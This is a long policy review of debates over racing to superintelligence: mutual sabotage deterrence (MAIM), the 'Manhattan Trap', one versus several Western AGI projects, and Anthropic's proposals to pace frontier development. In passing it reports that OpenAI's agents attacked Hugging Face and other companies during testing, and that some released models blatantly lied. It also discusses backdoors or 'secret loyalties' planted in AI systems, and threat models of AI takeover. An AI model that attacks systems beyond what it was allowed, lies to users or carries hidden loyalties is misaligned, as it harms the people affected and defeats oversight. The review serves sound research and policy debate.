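An American project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing while it was built. If the United States kept control of its system, it might be able to neutralise China's nuclear weapons and dictate terms. If it lost control, China would suffer along with everyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, and that even allies would have good reason to fear a recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI.

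Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Interference would probably begin with spying and covert sabotage. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities, so the government behind the project would have several chances to back down.

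The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, explains why retaliation can't do the same work in an AI race. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* the fixed cost of acting. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

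(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 910. If the chance is 90 percent, a prize of about 12 is enough. Nuclear powers stay safe by keeping this chance, π, low. But a country that loses the race to an aligned superintelligence has no way to hit back, and a misaligned one ruins both sides. So a rival that wants to stop the project has to act before it is complete.

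### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think something like MAIM already exists, because frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground, and most AI companies have poor security. To make it less likely to cause a war, they propose that governments tell each other what kinds of AI development they would sabotage, keep talking as the technology changes, build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them. Governments could later add inspections and ways to verify where chips are. The simplest version needs no treaty, though the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will hold off superintelligence for some years while states work out something easier to verify.

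In the meantime, countries could keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armies, and could cooperate to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. Many developers could continue working, provided none started a recursion.

This reverses Aschenbrenner's advice to lock foreign spies out, because MAIM works only if rivals can see and sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher point out that developers would need security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let hostile governments in. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want developers to reach level 5, the top of RAND's security scale. But a government that can get close enough to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it, which is what Christiano worries could happen during a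 pause.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues against a national project, using the assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage that overcomes even nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to lead to war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

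According to the case against an AI Manhattan Project, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but its buildings, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

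The third possibility is particularly damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan, because if the US had the two-year lead he wants, China would see that it was losing and have two years to act. Better security would make this worse, because if Chinese spies can't copy the American work to keep up, force may be China's only remaining option.

There is some evidence that states losing the race would use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is better evidence that people find the reasoning natural than that a real government would act on it. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version of their argument in AI Frontiers, notes that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at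 between one in three and even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, because rivals would keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. Alignment methods are most likely to fail during such a jump, as Aschenbrenner himself warns. Loss of control would also have worse consequences, because a system able to defeat every foreign army could defeat the army of the country that built it.

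For the same reason, whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would therefore have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier does when refusing an illegal order. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, which a secret race does not allow.

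Katzke and Futerman treat the two assumptions as simply true or false, which weakens their argument. A president who saw a 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage might well start a project, while a Chinese leader who saw the same chance might not risk bombing American data centres. The argument works best against people as confident as Aschenbrenner.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

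People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustration gives each country these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

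If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect inspections would be enough, and that a treaty would need little enforcement beyond each side's fear of a renewed race.

But this result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If racing alone were worth 9, each side would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other wouldn't race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government might value it that highly if it thought that it could control a superintelligence and be trusted with it, and that nobody would attack the project.

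Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It cares only about survival and counts both outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If the project also carries an independent 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead rises to 23.5 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and the United States should hold back. The 15 percent is invented, but the example shows that the prospect of an attack can reverse the decision with no change in anyone's view of alignment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) later also examined when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

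### Whether rivals could see the project and stop it

David Abecassis agrees in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which MIRI published as his own view, that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but he doubts that sabotage can work. His main objection concerns the red line that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no time to react, and that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to be better at programming is also better at AI research. Its developers can't predict by how much, and foreign spies would have to judge this from a distance.

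This is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military systems from civilian ones. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would use the largest data centres. But if ordinary commercial models keep getting closer to superintelligence, the suspicious project and the commercial one may use the same data centre.

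Hendrycks and colleagues say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He also expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued their AI projects at a slower pace. To deter a government that believes its survival is at stake, a rival might have to threaten things other than AI projects, which would make war more likely.

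Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related objection. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond. If it turned out to be faster, they say, states could agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. That comparison is weak, because no country could gain world dominance by attacking the grid. They reply more convincingly to Rehman that a project that has to defend itself against sabotage has less to spend on research, and that a government reveals its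 intentions when it ignores repeated warnings. They add that the project may choose safer methods if rivals mainly threaten the riskiest ones.

On this account, MAIM mainly delays a determined government rather than stopping it. Barnett and Scher worry that even the delay may not last, because frontier training may not always need so many chips and better defences could leave each side unable to sabotage the other. They add that two countries no longer afraid of each other might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would make MAIM more like the halt MIRI wants, but enforced by threats instead of an agreement.

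### Whether governments would act in time

Wildeford and Delaney's April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that governments would have the foresight to respond aggressively. It also questioned whether one country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. The second point is convincing for spying and cyberattacks, but Delaney points out that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the current norms between states. He adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

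In his December review, Delaney put rough odds on three steps that MAIM depends on. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

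For a national project, however, the first two steps matter most, and their combined probability is 42 percent. Delaney's figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China sabotages the project and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. He warns that Washington might think China was bluffing, because many of its past "final warnings" came to little. Kluth's September 2026 column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to a game of chicken, in which a driver wins by refusing to swerve unless the other driver also refuses. Leaders who see the race this way have a reason to ignore warnings.

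MAIM can be a poor way to keep the world safe and still be a good argument against a national project. Sabotage did not stop the race in Abecassis's exercises, but it would leave a national project under attack and rushed, without the slack that was supposed to let it work carefully.

This danger largely remains whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is easy, an American project will probably produce a superintelligence that does what Washington wants, so China has reason to stop the project. If alignment is hard, the project may produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, which Delaney observes would be no better for China. A person could be certain that one careful laboratory would solve alignment and still oppose creating that laboratory, because they expect a rival to stop it before it finishes.

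Letting the rival share control would help more. MacAskill's consortium initially leaves China out, so it could provoke the same response as an American project. It would, however, promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries that cooperated. Delaney suggests strengthening such promises by designing the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself that much. China would also have to trust the promise before the project succeeded, because China could not enforce it afterwards.

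## Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several

Merging American AI projects carries risks besides a rival's attack. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several on three other counts: how hard developers would race, how few people would hold power, and how easily spies could steal the models. Tom Davidson did the original thinking, and Rose Hadshar helped to develop it and write it up. They present the piece as a rough research note and updated it in March 2025.

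Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one. "Western" in practice means American, because they expect AGI too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter. Davidson later added that development is centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its general knowledge. Several companies under strict rules therefore don't count as centralised, even if a regulator must approve each training run.

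### Racing at home and with China

A merger would remove most of the pressure on American companies to race each other, though teams inside the project might still compete. But Davidson and Hadshar think the gain could be small because the government could restrain several companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products.

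The last of these depends on customers, and some evidence suggests that customers don't help much. Aaron Scher, who worked on MIRI's draft agreement, debated the note with Davidson on LessWrong in 2025. He pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including him, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against consumer pressure, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do better. The evidence is fairly strong because these customers could see the fault, and they would be less likely to notice a misaligned system that behaved well in everyday use.

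The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a longer American lead would leave more time to be careful, and pooling the country's chips should lengthen that lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A president who had presented the project to voters as the way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

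John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a merger would probably slow AI progress massively, and that Forethought's comparison had missed this, the most important consideration. He cited nuclear fusion, where researchers ran many small projects in the 1960s and learned quickly. Then a faction that wanted one very large reactor won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Another reader answered that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, so perhaps the field centralised because the problem was hard.

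Fusion is one disputed case, but the exchange showed that the note had treated slowness only as a disadvantage against China. Someone who expects alignment to take a long time would count it as a benefit. Davidson conceded that this was reasonable, but he still didn't favour slowing a project through bureaucracy, because that would also make its safety work less competent. On this question, a person's view of alignment does affect whether they want one project, since two people could agree on how much a merger would slow AI down but disagree about whether that was good.

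### Fewer people with more power

Davidson and Hadshar lean against a single project mainly because they expect it to concentrate power, partly by removing rivals. Other developers have the expertise to recognise abuse and a motive to expose it. Without them, a small group could more easily give an AI system "secret loyalties", hidden biases towards the group's interests. Such a system might slant its advice in the group's favour or contain a backdoor that only the group could use. Competition doesn't fully protect against this, because a chief executive can use a fierce race as an excuse to skip the checks that would catch secret loyalties.

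A merger would also reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell their best systems quickly and cheaply to avoid losing customers to each other. A monopoly can keep its best system and sell a weaker one at a high price. One reader thought this hardly mattered, since people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Davidson replied that the worry was the large gap in power between people with and without access to AI, which could have long-term effects. This reply is persuasive if AI is improving fast, because a group with sole use of the best systems could gain much power in those years.

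Finally, a single project would have closer ties to the government. The country has only one president and a limited number of senior officials, so they can work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon in 2026 because it was still a separate company.

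In the worst case, the people in charge could stage a coup and make their rule permanent. Davidson and Hadshar worry that even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in the future and humanity would explore fewer ways of living.

A well-designed project could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. The law could also require it to publish its risk analyses and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these checks depend on policy, whereas a company with competitors loses business if it stops serving its customers. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. MacAskill later tried to solve this problem with a design in which foreign governments hold kill switches.

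How much a merger would add to the danger depends on what would happen without it. If one of several companies pulled far ahead, the others could do little to restrain it. Davidson and Hadshar also mention a case where a merger would spread power. If separate American companies would otherwise leave China so far behind that the United States could dominate the world, a slow merged project might let China keep up. They give this case little weight because several things would have to go a particular way.

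### Security

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each and better access to the government's expertise. But it might also be much bigger. Hadshar gives the example of the government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000, which would give foreign spies more people to try to recruit.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect a merger to provoke earlier and more serious attacks. One reader objected that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it. Hadshar answered that the merger would convince China that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate. This is a good reason to expect more attacks if Chinese leaders currently doubt those claims, but if they already believe them, a merger would do little to change their views.

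Scher thinks several projects would be easier to steal from, because some companies care less about security than others and thieves can choose the weakest. In his made-up example, an attack on a single project succeeds half the time. If a thief has to divide the effort among three projects, the chance of success might fall to 33 percent for each, but the chance of getting at least one model is still 1 − 0.67^3, or 70 percent. For three projects to be as safe as one, each would have to keep the chance of a theft from it down to about 21 percent. These calculations assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently.

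Hadshar accepted that one project would probably be more secure, but argued that several would only need to be secure enough. She guessed that the government could bring between two and five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5, on RAND's security scale. She had little evidence for either claim, but security specialists could investigate both without taking any view on alignment.

The stronger security of a single project might also stop criminals and weaker states from stealing models, but not China, which has the skill to keep trying and would be more motivated. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think a merger would do more to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

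### A tentative verdict against merging

Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would be net bad because it would concentrate power. They expect China to race harder in response, and they think the government could regulate and protect several companies well enough.

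Forethought also thinks that how well people design and run either arrangement matters more than which one they choose. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few people with great influence in Washington, or an accountable body that shares access widely. Rules for several companies could prevent disasters, or could waste safety researchers' time and prevent nothing. Forethought doesn't measure these differences, but there is good reason to take the point seriously, because both arrangements depend on the US government. A government that would run a single project badly might well regulate several companies badly too, so people who distrust it can't avoid the problem by choosing a different number of projects.

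Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent. They say their conclusion could change if AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, were likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubt that either is that likely, but they have not modelled it.

A very simple model shows how this could work. Let *m* be the chance of an AI takeover and *d* the chance of a dictatorship if people stay in control. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is

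*m* + (1 − *m*)*d*.

Suppose that *d* is 5 percent with several projects and 15 percent with one, and that merging cuts the takeover risk by a fifth. If *m*, the takeover risk with several projects, is 10 percent, the total risk is about 15 percent with several projects and 22 percent with one. If *m* is 60 percent, the total is 62 percent with several and 56 percent with one. The single project becomes the better choice once *m* passes about 37 percent. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment could therefore disagree about merging even if they agreed on everything else.

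But this result relies on the assumption that merging reduces takeover risk. If a harder race with China cancelled that reduction, the single project would be worse at every value of *m* below 100 percent, because it would add a risk of dictatorship without making a takeover less likely. Hadshar made a similar point to a reader who said the whole argument depended on a low estimate of takeover risk. She said that even with a much higher estimate, the case for merging would be unclear, because merging might make the race with China worse.

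Most of the other conditions that would change the verdict have nothing to do with alignment. Davidson and Hadshar say they could be wrong if the government can protect one project but not several, if regulation fails to restrain American companies, or if China has too few chips to respond. They could also be wrong if someone designs robust checks for a single project, if only bad versions of the alternative are politically achievable, or if a merger will happen anyway.

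One alignment researcher in the discussion had begun drafting a post about the same question but stopped after considering who would run an American project. The researcher expected the incoming Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and thought everyone would die "unless alignment turned out to be ridiculously easy". The researcher opposed starting a single project soon because they thought alignment was hard and did not trust the government to deal with it. Davidson is much more optimistic about alignment, but in later comments he tentatively preferred an international pause in two years to one now, and supported efforts to make such a pause possible.

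### Each project as another chance of disaster

Scher's main reply to the note was that every additional project is another chance to build a catastrophic system. He compares developing an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If one bad draw could be fatal, people should draw as rarely as possible. The urn comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that humanity may eventually invent something that destroys it by default.

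If each project has a 10 percent chance of producing a catastrophic system, the total risk from several projects depends heavily on whether they fail independently or for the same reasons.

| Chance that | One project | Five independent projects | Five perfectly correlated projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system is catastrophic | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| At least one system is aligned | 90% | 99.999% | 90% |

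The first figure, 1 − 0.9^5, assumes that the projects are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, all five succeed or all five fail, so the extra projects add no risk. The true correlation is presumably somewhere in between. If there is an even chance that the projects are perfectly correlated or independent, the risk is about 25 percent. Scher calls the draws "somewhat independent" and uses an example risk of 5 percent per draw.

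There is some reason to expect a high correlation, since frontier developers use similar training methods, hire from each other and read the same research. The lying models Scher mentioned came from several companies, which suggests a common cause. But those companies noticed the lying and released the models anyway, whereas a catastrophic system might have a fault its developers had missed.

Researchers could get better evidence by testing every company's models in the same dangerous scenarios. If all the models failed in the same scenarios, that would point to a shared weakness, while failures in different scenarios would suggest more independence. Researchers could also test whether one company's fix works on another's models. MIRI would object that even these tests provide little evidence about systems strong enough to take over, so someone who holds a discontinuous view of alignment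 would learn less from them about whether those systems' failures would be correlated.

The calculation also shows that greater pessimism doesn't always strengthen the case for fewer projects. If projects fail independently, the case is strongest when each has about a one in three chance of catastrophe, since adding four projects to the first then raises the total risk from 33 to 87 percent. At 95 percent per project, the other four can add at most five percentage points, because the first would probably cause a catastrophe by itself. This helps explain why extreme pessimists such as MIRI would rather halt development than confine it to a single laboratory.

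A single project can also make several draws. If it trains five new systems, each with an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, it also has a 41 percent chance of catastrophe overall. Scher wants people to inspect each system closely, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and train another only when they are confident it will be safe. A single project provides this protection only if its leaders are willing to wait. One reader thought a merged project would find it easier to stop and investigate a warning sign, and Hadshar agreed with another reader that a single project would be easier to halt than many.

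The number of attempts to build AGI doesn't depend only on the number of Western companies. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* raises the possibility that individuals will get access to much more computing power while unsafe AGI remains far easier to build than safe AGI. Merging the leading companies wouldn't prevent individuals from trying to build AGI, except by making the companies' methods harder to copy.

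### Whether one success can save everyone

Hadshar replied to Scher that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. She worried more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one that coexisted with powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that one responsible laboratory could improve the prospects for everyone. It might share a solution to alignment, show experimentally that ordinary training produces power-seeking systems, or develop safety practices that other companies could afford to copy. He preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two in five chance of solving it.

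That comparison isn't quite fair to Scher, because it assumes that two of the five projects will succeed. If each project independently has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1 percent chance that all five do. Davidson's argument works if the successful projects can protect the world from the failures, and Scher's works if they can't.

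Scher thinks aligned AI systems probably can't protect people from misaligned ones, because he expects attack to be easier than defence. He argues that people are fragile, that an AI system might gain control by extorting a small number of them, and that an aligned system wouldn't help much if it arrived only three months before a misaligned one. In another discussion, he said he expected superintelligence to compress about a century of technological progress into five years. Aligned systems would have to defend against every lethal invention in that period, and a single failure could be disastrous. He accepts that killing everyone with today's technology would be hard and that some defences would work, but says most of those defences closely resemble central control of AI development.

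He also doubted that companies would share a valuable alignment method with competitors. But he thought sharing one would have about a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, compared with 30 percent for the experimental evidence and 20 percent for better safety practices.

Davidson expected that strong evidence of AI systems scheming against their developers would make every company check for scheming much more carefully. When he wrote, he thought there was essentially no evidence that ordinary training produced power-seeking systems. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked other companies during testing, and leading developers have signed the voluntary agreement of September 2026. These events fit his prediction fairly well, though the agents weren't trying to take over completely and the companies may have had other reasons to sign.

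The two men's views ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Davidson thought that for the next few years one good project would help more than one bad project could harm, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. He later became more worried about racing, and said that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. If each project carries an independent 10 percent risk, going from one project to two adds 9 percentage points to the total risk, and going from two to six adds about 28. The second project also provides much of the protection against abuse, because it is the first outside group able to expose abuse by the original project.

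### Whether a merger is inevitable

Some people accept that a single project is dangerous but think one is coming anyway, and conclude that it is best to start designing a good version early. Davidson and Hadshar agree that this would follow if a merger were inevitable, but they reject all three arguments they have heard that it is.

The economic argument for a single project is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Davidson and Hadshar expect rising costs to reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. If revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two companies could split the revenue and both profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and competition may produce enough innovation to make up for the duplicated work.

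The revenue calculation is too optimistic, because competition usually lowers total revenue as well as dividing it. One reader imagined a company that spends $10 million preparing to sell a model and earns $100 million as the only seller. If several companies offer similar models, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and each may lose its $10 million. The reader thought this outcome fairly unlikely in practice, but revenue well above twice the cost may still not support two developers.

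Others argue that an intelligence explosion will give the leading project a "decisive strategic advantage", in which case the projects would merge by conquest. Bostrom defines the term as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination, while Davidson usually means control of more than 99 percent of the world's economic output, with the ability to keep it indefinitely.

Davidson and Hadshar take this danger very seriously but think governments could prevent it. They suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its systems, and requiring it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one, where "effective" means adjusted for better algorithms. These measures would limit how far ahead the leader could get. They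 would also make strong models more widely available, which Scher warns against, and could make theft easier because more companies would have copies to protect.

People also expect national security to force the government to take over. Davidson and Hadshar answer that the government could get what it wants through defence contracts and partnerships. Another commenter thought the government would very likely take control of AGI projects before they transformed the world, but wouldn't merge them, partly because officials knew that a merger would slow the projects down. Hadshar doubted that Washington would agree in time even on how serious the situation was. In the two years after the note appeared, the government bought stakes in technology companies and threatened to compel Anthropic, but it left the laboratories separate. This supports the view that government control need not mean a merger,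 although two years is too short to rule one out.

### Proposals for either structure

Davidson and Hadshar think a good version of either arrangement is possible, so they would rather work on making both safer than campaign for one. They recommend research into better security and procedures for preventing secret loyalties, which would be useful however many projects there are. Another commenter agreed, arguing that the president and a few advisers would decide whether to merge the projects but would leave much of the design to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

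Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting a single project to pre-training and safety testing. In a fuller version of the idea in the discussion, more than five private companies could then adapt the resulting models, build products and sell access. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices, lobby politicians or use its own systems to influence the public. Western developers wouldn't race to pre-train larger models, because only one project could do so.

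They suggest that, if there are several projects, a central body should have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable system. Scher would count such strict rules as centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train which models and how. Davidson would not, because no single project would have sole control of the technology.

The difference between an approving body and a pre-training project matters if the people in charge turn out to be untrustworthy. An approving body could forbid a training run or favour one company, but it would have no powerful AI system of its own. The pre-training project would have the best models on its own computers before anyone else, and its leaders could stop sharing them.

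## Anthropic's case for slowing several companies together

Davidson and Hadshar would let several companies build frontier AI if a central body had to approve each large step forward. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed American legislation that would do something similar and would restrain Anthropic along with other companies. He believes developers can make AI safe and that stopping would be a mistake, but he thinks the leading companies are now moving too fast.

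### From a democratic lead to a slower pace

Amodei's early proposals were more about who should lead in AI than how fast anyone should develop it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead, partly by denying rivals advanced chips, and to offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported it. Anthropic has kept to this view, arguing in a paper on the US and China in 2028 that democracies already have far more computing power than China and mainly need to avoid squandering that advantage.

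In the United States, Anthropic at first asked for little more than transparency. Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought this was no longer enough, largely because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could threaten critical infrastructure. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and government authority to block or reverse a release. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the tests as covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

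Those rules would have stopped unsafe products without limiting how fast companies developed new models. Amodei called for such a limit in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

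### Why slow down now and not in 2023

When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all these things, so researchers can study real failures and test remedies. Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

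This is a continuous view of alignment in which timing matters. A pause helps little while models are too weak to fail in informative ways, and it comes too late once a model can overpower people. Amodei thinks we are between those points. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, better testing, running the laboratories more carefully, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

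But the comparison with bacteria also supports MIRI's position. If the models of 2023 were too simple to help us understand those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too simple to help us understand a superintelligence. Amodei can answer that the feared behaviours have now appeared, which makes it more plausible that lessons will carry over. MIRI's objection to such evidence still applies, because the July agents attacked real targets but had no chance of taking power.

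### Why a race to the top needs rivals

Amodei helped found Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could make the rest of the industry safer, which he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

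The mechanism depends on having rivals that can lose researchers to a safer company. If one government laboratory were the only place to do frontier research, dissatisfied researchers could leave the field but couldn't take a job with a safer competitor. So Amodei has a reason to want several developers even if he trusts his own company completely. His theory resembles Davidson's argument that one responsible laboratory can improve everyone's prospects, but Amodei's relies on competition to make other laboratories copy the responsible one.

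Recruitment may work better than the consumer pressure Scher doubted, because researchers can judge a laboratory's safety practices better than most customers can. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's recollection. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to help them get a job at Anthropic.

A better test came in September, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI made the same promise within a day, apparently because of competition. But Zvi reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

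Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety standards when it is ahead, staying ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that rivals then follow Anthropic on capabilities as well as safety, and that even the industry's best safety practices are still woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, raising every company to Anthropic's standard would not justify the acceleration.

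### Three steps and five principles

The September essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments could take in parallel:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
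3. **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step by itself. For the third step, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and mandatory testing before release. A mutual limit on recursive self-improvement might follow.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, he turned the first two steps into an outline for American law. The table below lists its five principles, with details from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

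| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders run tests, and the government can block training or use if the risk is unacceptable | Agreed to outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems |
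| Embedded evaluators | Government staff or licensed outsiders work inside every frontier company | Begun working with evaluators |
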